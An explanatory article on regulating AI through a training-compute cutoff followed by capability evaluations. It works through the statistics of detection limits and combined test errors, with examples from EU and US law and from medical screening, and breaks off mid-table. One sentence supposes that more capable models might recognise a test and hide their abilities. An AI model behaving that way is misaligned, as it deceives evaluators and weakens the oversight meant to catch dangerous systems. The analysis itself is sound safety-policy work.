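# Compute Screening Followed by Capability Evaluation: Detection Limits, Base Rates and Combined Errors

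## What a compute screen followed by an evaluation does

Compute screening followed by capability evaluation is a two-stage method for finding AI models that could do serious harm. A rule first selects every model whose training used more than a set amount of computing. Evaluators then test only those models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Governments have written such cutoffs into their AI rules since 2023, mostly because thorough testing is expensive and most models are harmless. Nobody has to test a model below the cutoff, however dangerous it may be.

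### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is a total, not a speed, and the law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled.

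Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff in European law, would take about 53,000 such chip-weeks, or some 4,000 chips for three months. In practice it takes longer because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

A developer can work out the total before training starts. For an ordinary language model a standard approximation is

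C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European cutoff. Developers have to settle N and D before they reserve the chips, and the bill gives them every reason to get the sum right. On what they call optimistic 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler put chip rental alone at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

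Which operations count is somewhat ambiguous. Pre-training is the long first run that gives a model its general abilities, and fine-tuning and other refinements follow it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the known relations between compute and performance are based on it and because re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be laborious. In their data, fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% excluding a small robotics model. Under EU law, everything meant to improve the model before release counts, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. For the model above, an extra 14% would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25, moving it from below the cutoff to above it. Developers now use far more computing for training after the first run than they did in 2024, so the choice of method matters more.

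### The case for an initial filter

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, so it needs a model to test. People have tried to forecast capabilities before training, but Heim and Koessler think such forecasts are still highly unreliable. Evaluators may run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, or use red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for particular dangerous abilities. Both take work because small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result, and evaluators who want to see a model's full abilities may have to fine-tune it first. Even then, failing to find a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Evaluations are also harder for outsiders to check than compute figures. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model, but confirming a capability may mean running the tests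 again.

Heim and Koessler use this contrast to argue for compute as an "initial filter". Training compute correlates with loss (the size of a model's prediction errors), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. Performance on a few tasks has worsened as models grew, some abilities seem to appear in jumps, and the risk from a given ability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They therefore consider compute only a very crude proxy for risk, but it is cheap to measure, available early and hard to reduce without making the model worse.

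Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure can justify light, provisional requirements, such as notifying a regulator and running evaluations, but that burdensome, lasting ones should wait for a better measure. Compute should therefore be used to choose which models to examine more closely, and the safeguards should depend on the results. They do allow a few precautions based on compute alone, such as tight security around the model, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They point to similar arrangements elsewhere, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform must assess its systemic risks once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU.

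The weakest point of a compute screen is the assumed correlation between compute and risk. Heim and Koessler cite Hooker, who in 2024 questioned whether compute tracks risk at all and warned that cutoffs may soon become obsolete. They reply that better algorithms do lower the compute needed for a given capability, but gradually. The rate reported in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* is faster than that suggests. It reports that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. After three years at that rate, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take one-sixteenth as much, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below an unchanged cutoff.

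Heim and Koessler also write that the models their filter removes are "highly unlikely to pose risks of large-scale societal harm". That may well be true of each model individually, but a regulator cannot infer from it how many of the removed models are dangerous. Answering that question requires the vocabulary of diagnostic testing.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the serial rule

A dangerous model, here, is one that truly has the capability the rule is meant to find, whatever the tests say. A safe model lacks it. Any test then sorts models into four groups:

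| | Dangerous model | Safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | a | b |
| Test negative | c | d |

A model is positive on the compute screen, or flagged, if it is above the compute cutoff. Flagged models go on to the capability evaluation, where "positive" means that the evaluators conclude the model is dangerous. We can calculate four measures from the table.

- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test identifies: a / (a + c).
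- Specificity is the share of safe models that the test correctly leaves alone: d / (b + d).
- The base rate is the share of dangerous models in a stated population before any testing: (a + c) / (a + b + c + d).
- Positive predictive value is the share of models called dangerous that really are dangerous: a / (a + b).

People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. Both have the same numerator, the number of dangerous models that test positive, but sensitivity divides it by the number of all dangerous models, while positive predictive value divides it by the number of all positive results.

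Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a base rate of 5%. The compute screen flags 40 of the 50 dangerous models, a sensitivity of 80%. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models but not the other 855, a specificity of 90%. Evaluators then test the 135 flagged models. They correctly identify 36 of the 40 dangerous ones and wrongly classify 19 of the 95 safe ones as dangerous, so the evaluation has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% among flagged models. Its accuracy on models below the cutoff is unknown because nobody has tested them.

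Under the serial rule, a model counts as dangerous only if it tests positive at both stages. In the example, 55 models do, of which 36 are dangerous and 19 are safe. The 865 models below the cutoff count as safe without being evaluated, although ten of them are dangerous. A model picked at random from this group is highly unlikely to be dangerous (about 1.2%), as Heim and Koessler's argument requires, but the group contains a fifth of all the dangerous models.

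### What "dangerous" means

None of these numbers can be calculated until someone defines the columns of the table. Doctors do this with a reference standard, such as a biopsy result, which they treat as the truth when they measure the accuracy of a blood test. AI has no agreed equivalent. An evaluation cannot serve as its own reference standard, because if "dangerous" meant "judged dangerous by the evaluators", the evaluators could never be wrong.

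A compute cutoff's sensitivity depends on how danger is defined. The cutoff flags the same 135 models under any definition, but the definition changes which models count as dangerous. For example, danger could be defined more narrowly as the ability to help design harmful biological agents. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. If 20 of the 1,000 models were dangerous in this narrower sense and only 5 of those were above the cutoff, the screen's sensitivity would be 25%.

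The definition of the target capability also affects how well a fixed compute cutoff works over time. EU law uses the standard of "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A fixed cutoff will probably keep flagging nearly all of the most advanced models, along with a growing number of far less capable ones. Other definitions are tied to a fixed harm, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, an example from the 2023 US order. As algorithms improve, models with that ability can be trained with less compute than the cutoff, and the screen's sensitivity falls.

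### The cutoffs in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and so belongs to the class of models "with systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

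The 10^25 cutoff in Article 51 of the Act still stands. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 50 and then Article 56, so it left the cutoff unchanged. The Commission can change the cutoff, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it had not committed to doing so.

In principle, an evaluation can release a European model from these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the procedure. Providers should estimate training compute before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the cutoff. With the notification, they may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and they may support the claim with achieved or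 forecast benchmark results. They bear the burden of proof. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. This procedure applies the serial rule in law, because a model that screens positive on compute is freed from the duties if the judgement of its capability is negative.

This route to release is limited, though. A provider cannot win release by pointing to safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The benchmark for release is also relative. The provider has to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but such a model could still be dangerous by a fixed standard. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page ties the provider's arguments to the notification, which may be due before training has finished, so the Commission may have only a forecast of capability to weigh and no evaluation.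 Heim and Koessler, by contrast, read the provision as letting providers drop their precautions once evaluations and risk assessments have shown that a model poses no systemic risk.

European law also has a second route to evaluation, for models below the compute cutoff. The Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria such as the model's size, training data and number of users. Designation can therefore raise detection above what the cutoff alone achieves, but only for models that somebody has already noticed. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

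Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on entering office, set the American federal cutoff at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government about models above the cutoff, describe how they protected them from theft and share any red-teaming results. The order did not require red-teaming, and good results did not end the reporting requirement. Heim and Koessler argued that companies should be allowed to relax their security measures after showing that a model was sufficiently safe.

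California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which defined the models it covered partly by compute, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A milder successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and the largest companies must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. These duties depend on the compute screen alone, since the statute has no procedure for exempting a model after a clean evaluation or for adding a dangerous model that falls below the cutoff.

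## Why the whole procedure cannot detect more than the screen

In the running example, the compute screen flags 40 of the 50 dangerous models. The evaluators never see the other ten, so they can find at most 40, however good they are. This limit is called the detection ceiling. The sensitivity of the whole procedure can be at most that of the compute screen, which is 80% here.

### The proof

The serial rule requires a positive result at both stages, and every model that is positive at both is obviously positive at the first. So the dangerous models that test positive at both stages are a subset of the dangerous models that the screen flags, and a subset cannot be larger than the set it belongs to. Dividing both numbers by the number of all dangerous models gives

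P(F and E | D) ≤ P(F | D)

where D means that a model is dangerous, F that the screen flags it and E that its evaluation is positive. P(F | D) is the share of dangerous models that are flagged. The left side is the sensitivity of the whole procedure and the right side is the sensitivity of the screen.

The proof holds however good the evaluation is, and whether or not the errors of the two stages are related, although many formulas for combined tests assume that they are not. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the general version for any number of medical tests. If a patient counts as ill only when every test is positive, the combined sensitivity cannot exceed the lowest sensitivity of any single test, however the tests are related. The evaluation therefore also limits the procedure's sensitivity to the share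 of all dangerous models that it would identify if it tested every one.

Lung cancer screening in the United States has a similar ceiling. The guidelines recommend low-dose CT scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and who still smoke or stopped within the past 15 years. Like training compute, age and smoking history are easy to establish, and they determine who gets the more expensive test. *Lung cancer screening eligibility and completion among adults diagnosed with lung cancer* (Zanazanian, Chieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 58 of 111 patients in a national survey (52%) had met these criteria when they were diagnosed. Even a flawless scan of every eligible person would have missed nearly half of these cancers. The sample is small and relies on people's memories of how much they smoked. Actual screening fell well short of the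 ceiling, as only 36 of 110 patients, eligible or not, reported a scan before their diagnosis.

The limit that a screen places on detection depends on the population. *Bridging the lung cancer screening eligibility gap* applied the same American criteria to 102,555 lung cancer patients who had no symptoms, and only 8.8% qualified for screening. Almost 95% of those who did not qualify had never smoked. A compute cutoff can have the same problem, because its sensitivity depends on what share of dangerous models are large.

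### The multiplication rules

The ceiling is only an upper limit. To get the actual sensitivity, we can follow the 50 dangerous models through the two stages. The screen flags 40 of them, and evaluators identify 36 of those 40. Since 36/50 is the same as 40/50 × 36/40, the overall sensitivity is 80% × 90% = 72%. In symbols,

P(F and E | D) = P(F | D) × P(E | F and D)

or, in words, overall sensitivity equals the sensitivity of the screen multiplied by the sensitivity of the evaluation among flagged dangerous models.

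The qualification "among flagged dangerous models" makes the rule exact. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) uses the same qualification for a program that finds faces in photographs by running a chain of tests on each part of the image. It defines each test's detection rate "on the examples that get through to it". An evaluation can have a sensitivity of 90% without the whole procedure exceeding the 80% ceiling, because the 90% is a share of the 40 flagged dangerous models and the 80% is a share of all 50 dangerous models.

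Medical writers often multiply sensitivities measured on separate groups of patients. In *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, Gass (2020) multiplies a first test's sensitivity of 95% by a second test's 80% to get 76%, and warns that this assumes the results are independent. If the tests' errors are related (conditional dependence), the simple product is wrong. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, on a disease of sheep, adds a covariance term to correct it. The exact rule needs no correction, because its second factor is the second stage's sensitivity among the true cases that the first stage flagged, which already reflects any dependence between the stages.

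The rule for false alarms has the same form. With S for a safe model,

P(F and E | S) = P(F | S) × P(E | F and S)

In the example, the overall false positive rate is 95/950 × 19/95, or 10% × 20% = 2%, so the overall specificity is 98%. The table below gives the full results for the example.

| Outcome | Dangerous models | Safe models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cutoff, never evaluated | 10 | 855 | 865 |
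| Flagged, then cleared by the evaluation | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Flagged, then judged dangerous | 36 | 19 | 55 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Under the serial rule, an evaluation can only clear models that the screen has flagged, so it cannot raise sensitivity or lower specificity. Here, adding it lowers sensitivity from 80% to 72% and raises specificity from 90% to 98%. Testing in series is usually done to reduce false alarms. In Gass's example, a first test with a specificity of 85% and a second with 99% have a combined specificity of 99.85%. She describes the common practice, as in HIV testing, of starting with a highly sensitive test and confirming its positive results with a highly specific one. That order makes sense only if the first test misses very few cases, because the second cannot recover them.

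The 20% false-positive rate also has to be measured on flagged models. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* reports that examples that pass an early stage are harder than typical ones, so later stages raise more false alarms at the same detection rate. Something similar probably happens with AI. Safe models above the cutoff are large and often very capable, so evaluators may find them harder to distinguish from dangerous models than they would small models that can barely do the tasks.

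### Two kinds of missed model

The procedure misses 14 dangerous models. Ten fall below the cutoff, and evaluators wrongly clear the other four. The screen therefore misses 20% of all dangerous models and the evaluation another 8%, for a total miss rate of 28%. *Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms* makes the same point about two tests for a viral infection, each with a sensitivity of 90%. The first test misses ten of every 100 infected babies. If the second still catches 90% of the infected babies who reach it, it misses another nine, so the two tests together detect 81.

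The two kinds of miss need different remedies. When evaluators wrongly clear a model, the test results remain, and someone can re-examine them or run a better test. For a model below the cutoff, the only record may be a compute figure, and a regulator may not have even that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, calls both kinds "false negatives", meaning systems that get no audit, or a weak one, and are more dangerous than that level of scrutiny would suggest. Either way, a dangerous model escapes proper attention, but better audits would help only with the models that get audited.

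Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they leave these partly to other kinds of regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a model with frontier capabilities without crossing a compute cutoff. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use far more compute than usual when the model answers questions. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the first training run can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, an enhanced model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European cutoff, could perform like an unenhanced one trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

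The ceiling can also fall over time. *Small models, big threats* (2026) analysed the records of more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that the model size needed for competitive benchmark scores had fallen by up to a factor of ten in a year. Training compute also depends on the amount of data, but if that stays the same, a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the compute. Suppose this puts ten more of the example's 50 dangerous models below an unchanged cutoff. The screen's sensitivity drops to 60%, and evaluators who still identify 90% of the dangerous models they receive now find 27 instead of 36. Because their success rate is unchanged, the regulator could not detect the drop from evaluation results alone.

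### What each improvement buys

A perfect evaluation would find all 40 dangerous models that the screen flags, a gain of four. A perfect screen would flag all 50, and if the evaluation still identified 90% of them, the procedure would find 45, a gain of nine. Perfecting both stages would gain 14, one more than the sum of the separate gains, because the present screen misses one model that the present evaluation would also miss.

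Improving the screen offers the larger gain here because it is the weaker stage. Let s be the sensitivity of the screen and e the sensitivity of the evaluation among flagged dangerous models. A perfect evaluation would add s(1 − e) to the overall sensitivity, and a perfect screen would add (1 − s)e, assuming e does not change. The second gain exceeds the first by e − s, so perfecting the weaker stage always adds more. With a screen at 95% and an evaluation at 60%, for example, a perfect evaluation would add 38 percentage points and a perfect screen only 3.

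Fine-tuning flagged models to bring out their full abilities could improve the evaluation, but in the running example it would catch at most four more dangerous models. The gain of nine from a perfect screen is less certain than it looks because it assumes that evaluators would do as well on models below the cutoff as on those above it. A specialised biological tool, for example, may need quite different tests. A real regulator would also have to lower the cutoff to flag more dangerous models, which would flag more safe ones too and add evaluations to pay for.

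### Longer chains and repeated evaluations

Some procedures have more than two stages. For example, a regulator might run automated benchmarks on flagged models and send only the high scorers to expert red-teamers. The multiplication rule still applies, as long as each stage's detection rate is measured on the dangerous models that reach that stage. If each of the three stages catches 95% of the dangerous models it receives, the whole procedure catches 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, and misses about one in seven.

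A single weak stage can sharply limit what the whole procedure detects. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, consider three tests for prostate cancer with sensitivities of 91%, 51% and 84%. If doctors require all three to be positive, and the errors are independent, they detect 39% of cancers. Even if the other two tests caught every cancer, doctors would detect only 51%. Requiring all three positives does raise specificity to 91%, compared with 78% for the most specific test alone.

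Long chains can still work very well if the early stages miss almost nothing. Viola and Jones calculate in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* that ten stages that each detect 99% of the faces reaching them detect about 90% overall. If each stage also lets through 30% of the faceless regions reaching it, only about six in a million of those regions get through all ten. Their final detector had 38 stages, most of which were rarely needed because the early ones rejected so much of each image.

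In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones call such a first stage a "classification pre-filter". It discards any region it labels as "non-face", so later stages cannot recover a face it misses. They accept a false-positive rate of 50% at this stage so that it almost never misses a face. They had thousands of labelled pictures of faces, and could loosen the first test until it caught practically all of them. A compute screen is also a pre-filter, but a regulator cannot tune its cutoff this way because nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed dangerous models.

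Evaluators could also catch more dangerous models by testing each flagged model several times and calling it dangerous if any round is positive. The table assumes that errors are independent between rounds. This overstates the benefit of repetition, since evaluators who overlook an ability once will often overlook it again for the same reason.

| Rounds of evaluation | Dangerous models found, out of 50 | Safe models wrongly condemned, out of 950 |
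|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 39.6 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 39.96 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 39.9996 | 63.9 |

With more rounds, the number of dangerous models found approaches 40 but cannot exceed it, while the number of false alarms keeps growing. If the evaluators instead required two positive rounds out of two, they would find only 32.4 dangerous models but wrongly flag fewer than four safe ones, averaged over many repetitions of the example.

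Repeated testing can detect more cases than a single test when nobody has filtered the population first. Böttcher and colleagues combine three COVID-19 antigen tests with sensitivities of about 75%, 68% and 69%. If one positive result counts as a positive overall, and the errors are independent, the three together detect 97.5% of infections, with a false-positive rate of 1.3%. The combination detects more infections than the best single test because every patient takes all three tests, whereas extra rounds of evaluation go only to models that the screen has flagged.

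### Reversing the stages

A regulator could in principle evaluate every model first and check training compute afterwards. If each test gives the same results in either order, the final verdicts would be identical, because both orders select the models that are flagged by the compute screen and positive on the evaluation. Böttcher and Felder show the same for medical tests, where the order changes the expected cost and harm of testing but not the combined sensitivity and specificity.

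Screening by compute first can cost much less than evaluating first. It takes 1,000 compute calculations and 135 evaluations, while the reverse order takes 1,000 evaluations and a compute calculation for each positive result. If the evaluators are as accurate below the cutoff as above it, they would correctly flag 45 of the 50 dangerous models and wrongly flag 190 of the 950 safe ones, so 235 models would go on to the compute check. If a compute calculation costs one unit and an evaluation costs 100, screening first costs 14,500 units and evaluating first costs 100,235. Both orders produce the same 55 final positives.

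Cheap tests should generally come early, and so should tests that give few positive results, because every positive result leads to another test. Böttcher and Felder's prostate example shows both effects. Two of the tests are blood tests, which Böttcher and Felder assume are equally costly, so the one with fewer positive results goes first. The third, an ultrasound examination with a probe in the rectum, goes last because they put its combined cost and harm at ten times that of a blood test.

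The serial rule can seem odd when evaluation comes first. On the assumption above, the evaluators would correctly identify nine dangerous models below the cutoff, and the compute check would then remove all nine from the list. A regulator would be very unlikely to ignore a positive evaluation because the model used too little compute. Yet the usual order removes the same nine models before anyone evaluates them, so nobody sees that they would have tested positive.

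In practice, the order of screening and evaluation would probably affect the test results. Evaluators with 1,000 models to examine instead of 135 would have less time for each and might miss more. A regulator who started with evaluations would also lose the early warning that compute estimates give.

### When the ceiling ceases to bind

The proof holds whenever the screen must flag a model before the procedure can classify it as dangerous. Lowering the compute cutoff can raise the maximum detection rate, and changing the definition of danger can raise or lower it, but the maximum is still the screen's sensitivity. If the screen flags every dangerous model, the maximum is 100%, and only the evaluation limits detection.

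To detect more than the screen does, the procedure has to identify some dangerous models below the cutoff. It also has to find enough of them to make up for the flagged ones that evaluators wrongly clear. The overall sensitivity is then

P(F and E | D) + P(not F and called dangerous | D)

This is greater than P(F | D) exactly when the dangerous models found below the cutoff outnumber the flagged dangerous models that evaluators wrongly clear. In the example, evaluators wrongly clear four, so they would have to find five of the ten unflagged dangerous models through a second route, such as designation by a regulator, before overall sensitivity passed 80%. Finding only two would still be worthwhile, but would bring the total detected to 38, below the 40 that the screen flags.

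A regulator could also drop the serial rule and treat a model as dangerous if either test is positive. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* compares a second test for patients who tested positive with a second test for those who tested negative. If the errors are independent, retesting the negatives gives a combined sensitivity of 1 − (1 − s)(1 − e), which is higher than that of either test alone unless one of them has a sensitivity of 0 or 1. In the running example, the regulator would treat all 135 flagged models as dangerous and evaluate the other 865. If evaluators are as accurate below the cutoff as above it, the procedure would find 49 of the 50 dangerous models. It would also wrongly treat 266 safe models as dangerous, instead of 19, and require more than six times as many evaluations.

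## When the errors of the two stages are related

Evaluators in the running example identify 90% of the dangerous models above the compute cutoff. Suppose they would identify only five of the ten dangerous models below it, or 50%. The two stages are then conditionally dependent, meaning their results are linked even among models of the same true status. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* similarly describes positive dependence as the second test being more sensitive among infected people who tested positive on the first test than among those who tested negative.

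Any two useful tests tend to agree across a mixed population, because both give positive results more often for dangerous models than for safe ones. Agreement across all 1,000 models would therefore not be enough to show conditional dependence, which is any link that remains between the two tests' results among the dangerous models alone or the safe models alone.

### Why large dangerous models are probably easier to catch

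A model trained with more compute tends to be more capable, and a dangerous ability should be easier to notice the stronger it is. The first claim is well supported. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 45% among major developers. For models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

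Training compute is only loosely linked to capability. Even after allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP would match the capability of an inefficient one trained with 10^25.

Evaluators may see a clearer difference between large and small models if they fine-tune them to bring out their full abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that developers can get from a given amount of compute once they have refined a model after its first training run. That limit rises consistently with compute, whereas the scores of unrefined models often do not. But when the study reduced scores on many benchmarks to a few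 underlying factors, only the main factor rose clearly with compute. A dangerous ability that depends on something else might be no easier to find in a large model.

All this evidence concerns ordinary benchmark scores, not the detection of dangerous models. Dangerous models probably differ less in ability than models in general, which would weaken the link between compute and ability among them. The direction of the dependence is a reasonable guess, but its size is unknown. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the correlation between compute and capability drifts as algorithms improve, so the dependence may also change.

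### Spectrum effects

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. They use the term "spectrum effect" for changes in a test's sensitivity and specificity that depend on the mix of people tested. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains this with a simple model. Each person has a true value of something, such as blood glucose, and counts as ill if that value is above a threshold. The test measures the value with some error. People near the threshold are the most likely to be misclassified, so the test misses more cases when many of the ill are only just above it.

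In the simulations, 20% of people were ill in both populations, but the test's sensitivity was 85% when true glucose values formed a single bell curve and 98% when the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups. For AI models, capability takes the place of glucose. The dangerous models below a compute cutoff probably include many that are only just dangerous, and a poor choice of prompts could be enough to make one of these look safe.

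The invented rates of 90% and 50% are close to those reported in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992), a study of 366 patients with suspected urinary infections at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Doctors estimated the chance of infection before every patient had a dipstick test. The dipstick caught 92% of infections in patients whose estimated chance was above one half, but only 56% in the others, although the second figure is very uncertain. The doctors' estimate corresponds to the compute screen here, except that patients with a low estimate also had the second test.

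Tuberculosis tests show similar gaps. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, cite a blood test for inflammation that catches 91% of cases with many bacteria in the sputum and 47% of cases with few. In their hypothetical example, based on figures from real studies, a swab test would detect 33% of all tuberculosis in the general population, 55% among people with a cough and 68% among people who seek care for their symptoms. Researchers who tested it only on people seeking care would report about twice the sensitivity it has in the general population.

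Developers who try an evaluation only on the largest models could likewise overestimate how well it works. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test developed in a high-risk group typically has lower sensitivity but higher specificity in a low-risk group. For AI, this would mean that evaluators miss more of the dangerous models below the cutoff but wrongly flag fewer of the safe ones.

### The covariance

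If evaluators tested all 50 dangerous models, they would identify 41 (82%), 36 above the cutoff and five below it. An analyst who knew only this figure and the screen's sensitivity of 80% might multiply the two and get 65.6%, or about 33 models. The two-stage procedure finds the 36 above the cutoff, or 72%.

The gap between the two figures is the covariance, which measures how far two results occur together more often than chance would produce. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, give the formula, which for the serial rule is

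serial sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 + covariance

Se1 is the sensitivity of the screen, and Se2 is the sensitivity of the evaluation over all dangerous models, including those that nobody evaluates. The covariance here is 72% − 65.6%, or 6.4 percentage points. We can also calculate it directly:

covariance = Se1 × (1 − Se1) × (sensitivity above the cutoff − sensitivity below it)

This gives 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.064. If evaluators did equally well on both sides of the cutoff, the last factor would be zero, and multiplying the two stages' rates would give the correct result.

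Kendall and colleagues report that in tuberculosis surveys, 42% of people with the disease had symptoms and 41% had bacteria visible under a microscope. If the two were independent, 17% would have had both, but 22% did, so the covariance was about 5 percentage points.

The errors of two tests need not be related. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* found that two blood tests for a disease of sheep tended to detect the same infected animals, which is unsurprising because both detect antibodies. It found no evidence of such a link between either blood test and a test for bacterial DNA in faeces. The errors of a compute screen and an evaluation of some narrow biological skill might also be unrelated.

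### Upper and lower bounds

Even if nobody knows the covariance, Se1 and Se2 limit what the overall sensitivity can be:

max(0, Se1 + Se2 − 1) ≤ serial sensitivity ≤ min(Se1, Se2)

Counting models shows why. Evaluators would identify 41 of the 50 dangerous models if they tested them all. At best, those 41 include all 40 that the screen flags, and the overall sensitivity is 80%. At worst, the screen flags all nine that the evaluators would miss, so they find only 31 of the 40 flagged models and the overall sensitivity is 62%. The zero in the formula applies when the two sensitivities add up to less than 100%, because the two tests might then identify entirely different dangerous models.

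Dendukuri and Joseph consider only positive covariances, which they say arise most often in practice. This restriction would narrow the range to between 65.6% and 80%. For given values of Se1 and Se2, stronger positive dependence raises the overall sensitivity toward the detection ceiling, but not above it. To reach the ceiling in this example, evaluators would have to catch every dangerous model above the cutoff and only one of the ten below it.

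The covariance could also be negative. More capable models might be better at recognising a test and hiding what they can do, in which case evaluators would detect large dangerous models less often than small ones. The overall sensitivity would then be between 62% and 65.6%.

### False alarms

The two stages' errors can also be related for safe models, and multiplying the error rates is much less accurate here. Evaluators wrongly flag 19 of the 95 safe models above the cutoff, or 20%. Suppose they would wrongly flag only 2% of the 855 below it, or about 17. Their false-positive rate over all safe models would be 36 in 950, or 3.8%. Multiplying that by the screen's false-positive rate of 10% predicts about four false alarms among the 950, but there are 19.

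The covariance of 1.6 percentage points raises the false positive rate from the predicted 0.38% to about 2%, roughly five times as high. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) state more generally, in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, that positive dependence among healthy animals lowers the specificity of tests in series. In this example, specificity falls from a predicted 99.6% to 98%.

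Two tests can raise a false alarm for the same reason. Kendall and colleagues describe how people who have recovered from tuberculosis can have lung damage that looks suspicious on a chest X-ray and leftover bacterial DNA in their sputum that produces a positive molecular test. With AI models, the shared cause could be general ability, which makes large safe models harder to tell from dangerous ones.

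Developers also deliberately make some of these false alarms likely. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they test models on proxy tasks and set the alarm level below the dangerous level of capability, to leave time to prepare safeguards. A model between the two levels tests positive although it is still safe by the definition used here, and large models are more likely than small ones to be in this range.

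A study of repeated bowel-cancer tests shows how large the error can be. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed patients who had the same stool test for hidden blood twice. Among 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the results had been independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. The correlation between the two results was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means perfect agreement. A test repeated on the same person should give the same result fairly often. The correlation among safe models in the running example is lower, at 0.28.

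### What a better screen would add

A perfect screen would lead to nine more dangerous models being found only if evaluators catch 90% of the dangerous models it newly flags. If they catch 50%, the procedure would find 41 dangerous models, a gain of five. A perfect evaluation of the models already flagged would still find four more, so the two improvements would help almost equally. Another five dangerous models are below the cutoff and would also be missed by the present evaluation, so finding them would require improving both stages.

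The table varies the evaluators' success below the cutoff and leaves everything else in the example unchanged.

| Dangerous models caught below the cutoff, if tested | Se2 | Se1 × Se2 | Covariance, in points | Actual overall sensitivity | Gain from a perfect screen |
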